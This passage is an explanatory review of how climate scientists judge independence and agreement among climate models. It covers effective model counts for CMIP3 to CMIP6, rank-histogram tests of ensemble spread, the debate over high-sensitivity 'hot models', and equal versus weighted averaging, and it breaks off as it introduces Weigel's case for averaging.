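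Two accurate models have similar outputs, but their small errors need not have the same pattern. Comparing errors instead of raw outputs therefore avoids part of the difficulty of judging independence. Abramowitz and colleagues expect the remaining errors to come mostly from processes that observations constrain weakly, which are the ones that matter for independence. But the result depends on which observational record is used, and two records of the same quantity can differ.

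### Can agreement confirm a result?

Philosophers and biologists were arguing about agreement between models well before climate scientists began to measure dependence. They disagree about whether a result's robustness across models is a reason to believe it.

The idea that agreement among independent models can count as evidence owes much to the ecologist Richard Levins. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he observed that biologists have to simplify so heavily that a model's result may come from the simplification and not from nature. He recommended building several models that make different simplifications but share one biological assumption, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If all the models give similar results, the simplifications are probably not responsible.

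Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to any use of several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. The standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, which Jean Perrin estimated by thirteen methods in the early 20th century. The methods had different possible sources of error, so agreement on a wrong value would have been a remarkable coincidence. Methods can also seem independent when they are not, and Wimsatt called the resulting agreement "pseudo-robustness".

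Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that comparing models with one another involves no data, and they rejected the idea that agreement alone could confirm a result without observation. Agreement does guarantee that a result is true if all the models in a set give that result and the set is known to include a true model. But the philosopher James Woodward has pointed out that scientists are rarely in that position, and every climate model is false in some respects.

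Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that the evidence comes from observations supporting the models' assumptions, both the one they all share and the ones on which they differ. The more fully the varied assumptions cover the plausible range, the safer it is to attribute a common result to the shared assumption. If there is also good reason to believe that assumption, there is good reason to believe the result. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, also defended Levins, calling robustness analysis a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

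Ten agreeing models raised the odds only because each was twice as likely to support the claim if it was true (0.8) as if it was false (0.4). Evidence for that difference has to come from the models' record against observations or from support for the physics inside them, because comparing the models with one another cannot establish it. Orzack and Sober are right that agreement without such evidence shows nothing, but Levins can accept this, since he assumes that the evidence exists.

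Climate scientists often relied on agreement between models without addressing whether the models were independent. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, looked through six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles whose authors took confidence from such agreement. They compare this to being impressed when very similar microscopes show the same thing on the same slide. They argue that agreement can be evidence only if it is possible for the models to disagree.

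Pirtle and colleagues found a related problem in studies that first select the models that best match past observations. Researchers studying the South Asian monsoon and others studying Arctic sea ice each selected six models from the same collection, but only one model was in both sets. If the six monsoon models share a feature that helps them simulate the monsoon, their agreement about its future may come from that feature. Pirtle and colleagues want researchers to explain what the selected models have in common before treating their agreement as support. They offer no measure of independence and doubt that a single one would suit every case.

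The philosopher Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) considers whether a prediction shared by several models is likely to be true, whether it deserves significantly more confidence than before, and whether the evidence for it is more secure, meaning less vulnerable to a mistaken assumption. One way to justify the first conclusion is to show that the ensemble probably contains at least one model good enough to settle the question at hand. Parker concluded that scientists could not show that such conditions held for the climate models of the time, and called the result disappointing. Agreement among those models was therefore not enough on its own to justify these conclusions, though the predictions could still be true and there could be other grounds for believing them.

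*Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2015) defends a different use of agreement, which does not require unrelated models. Lloyd, also a philosopher, considers a family of models that share a "causal core", in this case the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat. Laboratory experiments since John Tyndall's in the 19th century support this core. The models combine it with different treatments of clouds and ocean mixing, each of which has some observational support. The average of 58 simulations with 14 such models tracked the observed 20th-century warming of about 0.8 °C. Nineteen simulations with five models that included only natural influences, such as volcanoes, did not reproduce it.

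Lloyd argues that when varied models give correct results and there is evidence for their parts, this supports the core they share, and therefore the predictions that depend on that core. Pirtle and colleagues worry about what models share, but here the shared part is the hypothesis being tested, and it has evidence of its own. In terms of the earlier calculation, independent evidence for a shared assumption lowers the chance that it is a shared flaw. The argument is weaker where modellers took the past warming into account when adjusting their models, because the match with the record is then partly a result of those adjustments.

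Agreement can also help show which evidence bears on which result. Suppose a model predicts warming correctly but gets rainfall badly wrong because of one doubtful rule. If other models predict the same warming without that rule, the rainfall failure counts for less against the warming prediction. Lehtinen argues in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* that robustness increases confirmation in this way, by separating a result from the false assumptions that happened to accompany it.

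In the newer *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier attributes less of the problem to the models and argues that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses being compared are mutually exclusive. "Greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming" and "the sun caused most of it" exclude each other, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. Many explanations in climate science can be partly true together, and in those cases agreement is weaker evidence for one over another.

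How strongly agreement counts as evidence therefore depends on the kind of claim. In a 2007 study, 18 of 19 models agreed that the American Southwest would become drier over the following century. Pirtle and colleagues contrast it with a 2006 study of the Colorado River basin that projected only about 1% less precipitation over the year, and substantially more in winter. The evidence for the greenhouse effect that Lloyd describes supports the warming in all of these models, but it does not determine how rainfall in one region will respond, which depends on processes that modellers represent in uncertain and sometimes shared ways. The projection of a drier Southwest therefore relies much more on the agreement of the 18 models, and Parker's doubts apply to it more strongly.

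## How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

Related models in an ensemble carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Researchers sometimes express this loss as an effective number of models, the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the ensemble does. For example, an ensemble of 24 models might be worth eight independent ones. The effective number depends on what someone wants to learn from the ensemble, so it is different for estimating how far the average is likely to be from reality than for estimating how varied the models are.

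### The error of an average

Suppose n models predict the same quantity. Each model's error is as likely to be positive as negative and has standard deviation σ, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ.

The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of the sum consists of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average's error:

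(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When ρ = 0, the variance is σ²/n, the rule that Abramowitz and colleagues give for models with uncorrelated errors. When ρ is positive, adding models shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

If ρ is positive, we can think of each model's error as the sum of an error shared by all the models, with variance ρσ², and an individual error, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the individual errors. The spread also reflects only the individual errors, because the shared error drops out when we subtract one model from another. The expected variance among the models is therefore (1 − ρ)σ².

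If 24 models have errors with a standard deviation of σ = 1 °C and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, the expected variance among the models is 0.7, so they scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.84 °C. Dividing this by √24, as if the models were independent, gives a naive standard error of about 0.17 °C. The true variance of the average's error is 0.3 + 0.7/24 = 0.329, so the true standard error is about 0.57 °C, more than three times as large. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval of two naive standard errors on either side of the average will contain the true value about 45% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

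More models make the mistake worse, because the naive figure keeps shrinking while the true one hardly moves:

| Models | Naive standard error (°C) | True standard error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

The correlation ρ can't be estimated from the spread alone. An ensemble with a spread of 0.84 °C could have σ = 0.84 °C and ρ = 0, σ = 1 °C and ρ = 0.3, or σ = 1.87 °C and ρ = 0.8. With 24 models, the true standard errors in these three cases are 0.17, 0.57 and 1.68 °C. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to compare the models with observations, which don't yet exist for future climate.

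### Counting the CMIP3 models

Even for past climate, a single quantity is not enough to estimate the correlations between models' errors. Twenty-four models have 276 pairs, but one observed number gives only one error per model. Researchers can instead use maps, which provide an error for each model at every grid point.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, used this approach to make what they believed was the first explicit estimate of an effective number of models. They examined 24 CMIP3 models on 35 climate quantities, including surface temperature, rainfall, cloud cover, high-altitude winds and sea-surface saltiness. For each quantity and season, they subtracted the observed average for 1979–1999 from the simulated one at every grid point, then divided by the observed standard deviation there. This gave error maps in comparable units.

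The average correlation between two models' errors was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity, and was highest for rainfall, atmospheric moisture, cloud and surface temperature. To find out whether the models resembled one another beyond these common errors, Pennell and Reichler standardized each model's error map, then subtracted the average error map multiplied by the model's correlation with it. The remainder was uncorrelated with the average. For winter rainfall, the American GFDL model followed the average pattern most closely (a correlation of 0.81) and Japan's MRI model least closely (0.52). The correlation between these two models' errors fell from 0.36 to −0.13 after the subtraction.

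They then estimated the effective number in two ways. One uses pairs of grid points far enough apart that one does not simply repeat the other. Each point has a list of 24 errors, one per model, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two lists for many such pairs. Even if the true correlation is zero, the calculated values will scatter by chance, and they scatter more when the lists are short. After a standard transformation (Fisher's z), the variance of the scatter is about 1/(M − 3) for lists of M independent values. For 24 independent models, that is 1/21, or about 0.05. A variance of 1/6, or about 0.17, would match lists of only nine independent values, so the effective number would be nine.

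The other method uses the table of correlations between every pair of models' error maps. Such a table has as many eigenvalues as there are models. The eigenvalues, written λ, show how much of the total variation lies along each of a set of unrelated patterns. The effective number is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

For 24 unrelated models, every eigenvalue is 1, and the formula gives 24²/24 = 24. For 24 identical models, one eigenvalue is 24 and the rest are 0, so the formula gives 24²/24² = 1. For eight unrelated models, each submitted three times, eight eigenvalues are 3 and the rest are 0, so the formula gives 24²/72 = 8.

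For the northern hemisphere, Pennell and Reichler found about 9 effective models with the grid-point method and 7.5 with the eigenvalue method. Both numbers were about two higher in the tropics. These are averages across climate variables, and results for single variables ranged from about 3 to about 15. When the researchers did not subtract the models' average error pattern, the eigenvalue method gave three to four. The grid-point result hardly changed, because calculating a correlation across models already subtracts their average at each point.

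They also drew random subsets of different sizes to see how the effective number of models grew. Twelve models carried about 75% of the information in all 24. They extrapolated that a 25th model would add about 1% with the grid-point method or 1.5% with the eigenvalue method, compared with 4.2% (1/24) if all the models were independent.

Similarity between models from the same centre explains little of the gap between the effective and actual number of models. After Pennell and Reichler removed the average error pattern, nine pairs of models had significantly correlated errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But when they dropped one model from each of six of these pairs, the effective number rose by less than 10%. They concluded that models throughout the ensemble are similar.

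### Why the answer depends on the definition

The formula for the average's error leads to an effective number of its own. We can ask how many independent models would have an average as accurate as that of the n correlated ones. Setting σ²/m equal to σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) and solving for m gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When every pair of models has the same correlation, the eigenvalue formula reduces to nearly the same expression, with ρ² in place of ρ:

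m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

At n = 24 and ρ = 0.3, the first formula gives about 3.0 effective models and the eigenvalue formula gives about 7.8. When ρ is positive, the eigenvalue formula always gives the higher number because it squares the correlations, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller.

| Correlation ρ | Variance formula, 24 models | Eigenvalue formula, 24 models | Variance formula, unlimited models | Eigenvalue formula, unlimited models |
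|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 19.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2 | 4 |

The variance formula measures how well the average cancels errors, and the eigenvalue formula measures how many different error patterns the models contain. Suppose two models have equal and opposite temperature errors everywhere. Their average has no error, so the variance formula gives an infinite number of models. The eigenvalue formula gives one, because the two models' error maps show the same pattern with opposite signs.

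After Pennell and Reichler removed the average error pattern, the correlations between models were positive for some pairs and negative for others, and averaged slightly below zero. The eigenvalue formula squares the correlations, so both kinds lower the effective number of models. An effective number of 7.5 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.31, ignoring the sign. Most of these leftover errors would cancel in an average of the models, but the common pattern that was removed would not. The 7.5 therefore measures the variety among the models, not the accuracy of their average.

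In the worked example, the average is as accurate as that of 3.0 independent models, but dividing the observed scatter of 0.84 °C by √3 still understates its standard error, giving 0.48 °C instead of the true 0.57 °C. The scatter is too small because it leaves out the error that the models share. The correction has to account for both the effective number of models and this shared error.

A low effective number is also weak evidence that modellers copied one another. If reality is like one more draw from the same distribution as the models, even unrelated models have errors correlated at 0.5, and 24 of them would have an effective number of 3.6 under the eigenvalue formula. That is within the range of three to four that Pennell and Reichler found when they did not remove the average error pattern.

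The smoothness of the maps probably lowers the numbers too. Pennell and Reichler noticed that smooth, large-scale fields, such as temperature high in the atmosphere, gave low counts, while patchy fields such as rainfall gave high ones. They suggested that small-scale features allow a wider range of outcomes. Chance correlations also lower the count. If a map contains only about a dozen independent features, two unrelated error maps will typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, and the eigenvalue formula will give a count of about eight for 24 unrelated models. Pennell and Reichler report that both methods were reliable on artificial data, so chance may not account for the whole shortfall. But it would help explain why dropping near-duplicate models made so little difference.

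### Eight independent models would be too good

Annan and Hargreaves object that the theoretical basis for effective numbers is unclear and that the results, taken at face value, are startling. Suppose CMIP3 contained eight independent models, in the sense that each model's climate sensitivity is equally likely to fall above or below the real planet's. The real value would then lie outside the models' range only if all eight were too high or all eight too low. The chance of that is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128, so the CMIP3 range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C would be a 99% interval for the real sensitivity.

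The same reasoning would apply to anything else the models simulate, such as regional rainfall or the extent of sea ice. Scientists could be virtually certain that the truth lay within the models' range, even for processes that every model represents badly. Annan and Hargreaves consider this unrealistic, given the limitations all climate models share.

Their objection rules out using the number in this way. Replacing 24 with 8 reduces the sample size but still assumes that the models' estimates centre on the truth. If the models share an error, their estimates centre on some other value, and the effective number does not show how far that value is from the truth. If reality is one more draw from the same distribution as eight independent models, it has a 2 in 9 chance of falling outside their range, so the range is a 78% interval. That is more believable, but still optimistic if all the models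 share an error.

The objection does not show that Pennell and Reichler miscalculated the number. They had removed the average error, which is what could put the truth outside the range, and they measured errors in maps of present climate, not in sensitivity. They acknowledge that a model's skill at simulating average climate may have little to do with its skill at simulating trends. But they present their work as a response to standard errors that are too small, so a reader could easily conclude that the remedy is to put the smaller number into the usual formula.

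### Estimates for later ensembles

For CMIP5, Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, defined the effective number from the distances between models' outputs. They compared 36 models on seven variables, including temperature, rainfall, humidity and sea-level pressure, averaged over 1970–2000. After condensing the data to nine dimensions, they measured the distance δ between each pair of models and converted it to a similarity:

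S = exp(−(δ/D)²).

Researchers have to choose D, the "radius of similarity". The similarity between two models, S, is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 if they are much further apart than D. Each model's weight is 1/(1 + the sum of its similarities to all the others), and the effective number of models is the sum of the weights. Two identical models and one very different one have weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so they count as two. Two models exactly D apart have a similarity of 0.37 and a weight of 0.73 each, so they count as about 1.5.

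To choose D, Sanderson and colleagues generated many random ensembles with the same number of points and the same variance as the real one, and recorded the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour. The 36 models counted as 22.5 when D was set at the 50th percentile of these distances, and as 15.5 when it was set at the 90th. Neither choice is wrong, so the effective number of models depends heavily on how it is defined.

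These figures are much higher than the 7.5 to 9 for CMIP3, but the two studies measure different things, so the increase does not show that climate models became more independent between the two phases. These figures depend on distances between model outputs. Adding the same error to every model leaves those distances unchanged, so an error common to all 36 models would not lower the count. The count also has no ceiling like that of the variance formula, and it keeps rising as long as researchers add models that are far from the existing ones.

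Near-duplicates may matter less for the accuracy of an average than the counts suggest. In one example, Annan and Hargreaves add eight close relatives to an ensemble of 15 independent models. Each of the eight models with a relative then has about 1.4 times its original influence on the average. Their measure of effective size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights (where the weights add up to 1), falls from 15 to 14.6. The relatives therefore add almost nothing to the average but barely reduce its accuracy. Annan and Hargreaves warn that the problem would matter more if copies of a few models came to dominate an ensemble. CMIP6, where three families supplied about 70% of the entries, is closer to that situation than CMIP3 was.

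For CMIP6, the nearest equivalent is the 19 groups into which Merrifield and colleagues sorted the models. Counting groups is cruder than Sanderson and colleagues' method, because two models are either in the same group or not.

Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes in the CMIP archive. They state that the number of independent models is smaller than the number taking part, and still cite Pennell and Reichler and two other studies from 2008 and 2011 for this. They add that no definition of independence is generally accepted.

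### What the number is good for

An effective number is most useful for questions that concern only the models, such as which ones a researcher can leave out. Sanderson and colleagues removed models one at a time, based on their similarity to others and their accuracy. The first ten removals hardly changed the effective number, especially with the larger radius. Many of the ten were near-duplicates of other models, differing only in whether they simulated the carbon cycle, which did not affect the variables compared. A researcher who can afford to use only some of the CMIP5 models in a regional study could drop these ten and lose very little variety.

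Researchers often look across models for a link between something observable, such as present-day cloud, and something unknown, such as climate sensitivity. The effective number of models matters here too because, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, repeated models make such links look more significant than they are. With 24 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. With eight, it has to exceed about 0.71, so a correlation of 0.5 would be significant with 24 models but not with eight. The grid-point method suits this purpose well because it measures how widely correlations across models scatter between places that should be largely unrelated. Its estimate of nine for CMIP3 is a reasonable warning against using 24, although real physical links between distant places could make the estimate too low.

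Researchers can also use the number to track whether a growing ensemble is becoming more varied, if they apply the same method to the same quantities each time. The published figures for CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 do not meet this condition.

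## Is the spread of climate ensembles too narrow?

If the models in an ensemble share errors, its spread should be too narrow. Around 2010, many climate scientists thought CMIP3 had this fault. For quantities already measured, researchers can test for it by checking how often observations fall at or beyond the edge of the models' range.

### How a rank histogram works

Suppose four models simulate the average July temperature of a town as 14, 15, 17 and 18 °C. The observed temperature can fall in five positions: below all four models, in one of the three gaps between them, or above them all. An observation of 15.6 °C falls in the third position. If reality behaves like one more model, each position has a probability of 1/5. With n models there are n + 1 positions, each with a probability of 1/(n + 1).

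One town is little evidence, so researchers repeat the ranking at every point on a map and plot how often the observation took each position. This plot, called a rank histogram, is roughly flat if reality behaves like another model. If the spread is too narrow, the observations fall below or above every model too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the spread is too wide, they cluster in the middle and the histogram is domed. A slope means the models are generally too high or too low.

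The test can easily detect large faults. If reality is typically twice as far from the ensemble average as the models are, and both follow normal distributions, reality will fall outside the middle 90% of the models about 41% of the time instead of the expected 10%.

A flat histogram is necessary for a trustworthy spread, but not sufficient. Abramowitz and colleagues add that the method comes from weather forecasting, where the spread reflects chaotic weather, and is harder to interpret when the spread comes from differences in how models represent the climate.

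### Average climate

Annan and Hargreaves applied the test to CMIP3 in 2010, using maps of surface temperature, rainfall and sea-level pressure. The histograms' departures from flatness were statistically significant but small. In a blog post about the work, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, Annan (2010) wrote that the spread was "if anything too broad". He argued that other researchers had found the ensemble inadequate because they judged it by the truth-plus-error picture.

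CMIP5 gave a similar result. The histogram for 28 models and nine variables, including rainfall and the energy leaving the top of the atmosphere, was slightly domed, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Perturbed-parameter ensembles, which vary the numbers inside one model, mostly failed the same test. Their histograms were U-shaped because, over large areas, every variant was too high or every variant was too low. One ensemble of eight runs did better. It combined the cloud, convection and turbulence rules from two versions of the Japanese model MIROC in every possible way, so its members differed in form as well as in parameter values. A test with only eight runs is also easier to pass. Giving every member the same structure, the extreme case of dependence, therefore does narrow the spread, as expected. The CMIP ensembles seem varied enough to avoid this for average climate.

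There are two reasons to be cautious about the CMIP result. Smooth maps hold few independent pieces of information, perhaps a dozen, so the test can miss moderate faults. Modellers also know the present climate and tune their models towards it. Tuning would place the models around the observations, which could produce a dome even if their spread for other quantities were too narrow. Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, since modellers had also tuned several of the single-model ensembles that failed.

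### Trends, region by region

Trends are a harder test, because modellers have adjusted their models to them less closely. *Reliability of regional climate model trends* (van Oldenborgh, Doblas Reyes and colleagues, 2013) compared observed local trends since 1950 with 91 simulations by 37 CMIP5 models. The temperature histogram was flat at first. Up to 10% of the area warmed more slowly than in 95% of the models, compared with an expected 5%. This difference is within the range expected by chance, which the paper estimated by treating each model in turn as reality.

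They then divided each model's local warming by its own global warming, to see whether the model put the warming in the right places. On this measure the ensemble was overconfident, with far too many observations at the edges of the models' range. The Netherlands shows how the first result came about. The few models that matched the observed warming there did so because they warmed too fast everywhere.

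An ensemble's range can include the observed warming even when all its models share the same error. Suppose the globe has warmed by 0.8 °C and a certain region by 1.6 °C, twice as much. In every model the region warms only 1.2 times as much as the globe, but the models' global warming ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 °C. Their regional warming therefore ranges from 0.72 to 1.68 °C, which includes the observed 1.6 °C.

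Western Europe and large parts of the Indian Ocean had warmed faster than the CMIP5 models simulated, and much of the Pacific had warmed more slowly. For rainfall over land, the ensemble was overconfident on both measures. *How Credibly Do CMIP6 Simulations Capture Historical Mean and Extreme Precipitation Changes?* reports that the CMIP6 models have skill over large parts of Europe and Asia but lack it in western North America and parts of Africa. The models tend to fail where observed rainfall has decreased but they simulate an increase.

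Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed how well models reproduce many observed trends. They count global warming, the rise in total atmospheric moisture and the warming of the Arctic among the successes. The failures are mostly regional:

- Most models simulate faster warming in the eastern tropical Pacific than in the west, but the observed contrast has changed in the opposite direction.
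- Models warm the Southern Ocean, but its surface cooled slightly after 1979.
- In dry regions, models increase the moisture in the air near the ground, but observations show no increase on average.
- Summers in western and central Europe have warmed and dried more than models simulate.

The Pacific is the clearest case. Only one of 495 simulations had a trend as large as the best estimate from observations, and only 20 exceed even the low end of the observed trend's uncertainty range. Natural variability is large in this region, but the simulations include many repeated runs that sample it, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Models with finer grids make better forecasts for both the Pacific and the Southern Ocean several years ahead, which suggests that the coarse grids nearly all the models share may be part of the cause.

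Some mismatches between models and observations have disappeared after closer study. Scientists once thought the tropics were widening much faster than in models, but newer observational records and a better allowance for natural variability removed most of the difference. Simpson and colleagues also warn that a mismatch is easier to publish than a match, and that anyone who checks enough regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance. Researchers also dispute some apparent matches. Antarctic sea ice expanded for 35 years, contrary to most models, then fell to record lows. Some researchers took the fall to mean that models and observations agreed again, but Roach and Polvani (2026) reached a different conclusion after examining a large number of CMIP6 simulations.

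### Why a match with the past says little about the future

A model can match past warming because two errors cancel. Suppose greenhouse gases add 3 watts of heating per square metre in two models. In model A, aerosols reflect 1 watt back to space, and the remaining 2 watts warm the planet by 0.5 °C per watt. In model B, aerosols reflect 1.75 watts, and the remaining 1.25 watts warm the planet by 0.8 °C per watt. Both models simulate 1 °C of past warming.

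If greenhouse heating doubles to 6 watts and cleaner air cuts aerosol cooling to 0.5 watts in both models, the net heating is 5.5 watts. Model A then warms by 2.75 °C and model B by 4.4 °C, even though they fit the past record equally well.

If every modelling group had adopted model B's aerosol effect but model A's were correct, the models would all reproduce past warming and overestimate future warming by 1.65 °C. They would also agree with one another, and a rank histogram of past warming would not reveal the error.

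Real models show signs of both problems. Simpson and colleagues describe evidence that CMIP5 simulations matched the observed loss of Arctic sea ice only if they warmed the whole planet too much. They also note that CMIP5 models missed a weakening of summer storm tracks in the northern hemisphere that CMIP6 models capture. The difference may come from the shared aerosol data that CMIP supplied to the models, although researchers have tested this rigorously in only one model.

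Climate models now simulate the present better, but they do not agree more closely about the future. The University of Hamburg's *Modern climate models are more accurate than ever* (2026) describes a comparison of 176 models from the past 30 years, in which temperature maps became more accurate on average. Yet the range of climate sensitivities widened from CMIP5 to CMIP6, the two most recent completed generations of models.

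### The hot models

Nobody can construct a rank histogram for climate sensitivity, because there is only one Earth and nobody has observed its temperature stabilize after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists can instead compare the models' range with ranges assessed from other evidence.

In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming observed since the 19th century, and past climates such as the last ice age. They put climate sensitivity between 2.6 and 3.9 °C with a probability of about two in three. The IPCC's 2021 report reached a similar range, 2.5 to 4.0 °C. Such a narrow range also depends on the three kinds of evidence not sharing an error.

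The table compares the middle 90% of the models with the assessed ranges that have a 90% probability.

| Estimate | 90% range of climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|
| CMIP5, 29 models | 2.2–4.4 |
| CMIP6, 37 models | 2.4–5.5 |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.3–4.7 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.0–5.0 |

The CMIP6 range is wider than that of Sherwood and colleagues, and about as wide as the IPCC's but higher. Of the 37 CMIP6 models, 17 (46%) had a sensitivity above 4 °C, while the IPCC's two-in-three range implies only about a one-in-six chance of a value that high. In a larger set of 55 models, 10 were above 5 °C, according to ClimateForesight's *The “hot model” problem*. Scientists came to call these the "hot models", and they tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly.

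For its main warming projections, the IPCC gave more weight to the models that best reproduced past warming and combined them with the assessed climate sensitivity. This was the first time it had not taken those projections directly from the models' average and range. Other researchers kept using the plain average. ClimateForesight cites a study of mass extinction in the ocean that used CMIP6 averages under a high-emission scenario and arrived at about 18 °C of warming by 2300.

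In *Nature* in 2022, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues proposed two remedies for models that run too hot. To study a world 3 °C warmer, a researcher can use each model's results from when it reaches 3 °C, whether that is in 2070 or 2100. Hot models remain useful this way because many effects depend much more on the amount of warming than on its date. If the date matters, the researcher can keep only the models whose response lies in the IPCC's likely range. The usual measure is the transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, for which the IPCC's likely range is 1.4 to 2.2 °C. Hausfather reports that this screen reproduces the IPCC's projections while keeping most of the ensemble.

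A range derived from models can also be far too narrow. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) describes a 2024 analysis of 31 models that gave more weight to those consistent with one common sensitivity. That analysis put climate sensitivity between 3.18 and 3.44 °C with 95% confidence. The weighting is close to the truth-plus-error picture, and such a narrow interval could easily miss the true value if the models share an error.

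### Were the hot models right?

Recent warming has complicated the case against the hot models. In December 2025 Hausfather compared three generations of models with observed global temperatures, in a post that Skeptical Science republished as *Comparing climate models with observations*. In the table, "range" means the 5th to 95th percentile of the models.

| Ensemble | Average warming rate since 1970, against observations | Observed warming rate over about the past 15 years |
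|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | about the same | above the models' range |
| CMIP5 | about 10% faster | above the models' range |
| CMIP6, all models | about 23% faster | slightly above the models' average |
| CMIP6, screened | similar | inside the models' range |

The narrower CMIP3 and CMIP5 ensembles fit the long record better but do not contain the recent trend. The wider CMIP6 ensemble contains both, although its average is too warm over the long period. Whether a spread is too narrow therefore depends on the period examined as well as the quantity measured.

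Part of the recent warming trend is probably natural. The world has warmed at about 0.4 °C per decade over the past 15 years, but that period began with a cool La Niña year in 2011 and ended soon after a warm El Niño. Hausfather puts the human-caused rate at about 0.27 °C per decade, which fits the screened models better than the full set. Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026) reports that Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf have a higher estimate, about 0.35 °C per decade since 2015. By contrast, Perkins's *Heating Up to Expectations* (2026) reports that Michael Mann and colleagues argue the record heat of 2024 was in line with model projections.

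A 2026 study led by Gergana Gyuleva at ETH Zurich challenges the grounds for excluding the hot models. Earlier studies graded models against warming between 1981 and 2014, as Aris (2026) explains in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. Gyuleva's team filtered out natural variability and found that this variability had reduced warming in those years, so models that were about right would have looked too hot. The team also compared the models with satellite measurements of the radiation entering and leaving the planet since 2001. The models that did well on both tests had a transient response of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, with a best estimate of 2.25 °C, which is 25% above the IPCC's 1.8 °C.

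If this result holds, the usual screen at 2.2 °C removes models from the upper part of the plausible range. Gyuleva says the result needs confirmation from other evidence. Drew Shindell of Duke University considers the filtering a step forward but is not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good test of models. Sherwood calls the conclusion plausible but says further progress will require better models. Jiang and colleagues weighted 37 CMIP6 models by their fit to temperatures from 2016 to 2024 and also found more warming per tonne of carbon dioxide than the IPCC did. Their test period includes the recent record years, so the two studies are not entirely independent evidence.

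Both studies use existing CMIP models. Simpson and colleagues report that models underestimate how much the planet's energy imbalance, the gap between incoming and outgoing radiation, has grown since 2001. If the observed trend lies near the edge of the ensemble, the models closest to it are the best available but may still share the error. The same ensemble can therefore be too narrow for the change in the energy imbalance even if it is too wide for climate sensitivity.

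### What related models do to the spread

Adding copies of a model can narrow the spread, widen it or shift the average, depending on where that model lies in the ensemble's range. For example, five unrelated models might have climate sensitivities of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 °C, and other centres might then submit four near-copies of one of them.

| Ensemble | Average (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) |
|---|---|---|
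| Five unrelated models | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| With four more copies of the 4 °C model | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| With four more copies of the 6 °C model | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| With two more copies each of the 2 °C and 6 °C models | 4.0 | 1.7 |

CMIP6 most resembles the ensemble with extra copies at the high end. Merrifield and colleagues measured the effect by picking one model at random from each family 10,000 times. This lowered the CMIP6 median sensitivity from 3.87 to 3.44 °C and closed more than 60% of the gap between the CMIP5 and CMIP6 medians. It also narrowed the range of the middle half of the models from 3.0–4.72 °C to 2.85–4.29 °C, so the related models had widened that part of the ensemble. In CMIP5 the same procedure moved the median by only 0.11 °C, because the copies happened to be spread more evenly. Kuma and colleagues also found that weighting models by code ancestry partly reconciles the two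 phases.

Related models did not create the highest values, however. The 95th percentile of CMIP6 did not change when related models were accounted for, because two of the hottest models, Canada's CanESM5 and the American E3SM-1-1, had no close relatives by Merrifield and colleagues' measure. Including related models made high sensitivity look more common than it would have with one model per family, but the argument that those values are too high rests on evidence from outside the ensemble.

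Removing copies also cannot correct an error that every family shares. For example, picking one model from each family could not bring the observed Pacific trend into the middle of the range, because hardly any simulation reproduces it.

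## Should every model get an equal vote?

Model democracy is the practice of giving every model in an ensemble the same weight. In an ensemble of 30 models, each contributes one thirtieth of the average, regardless of how accurate it is or how many of the others resemble it. The IPCC weighted models equally in its main warming projections until its 2021 report, and many researchers still do. The alternatives are a performance weight, which is higher for models that match observations more closely, and an independence weight, which is lower for models that resemble others in the ensemble. Some schemes combine the two.

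### The case for equal votes

Averaging has a simple mathematical justification, set out by Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*. If the models predict m₁, m₂ and so on, their average is M and the observed value is x, then

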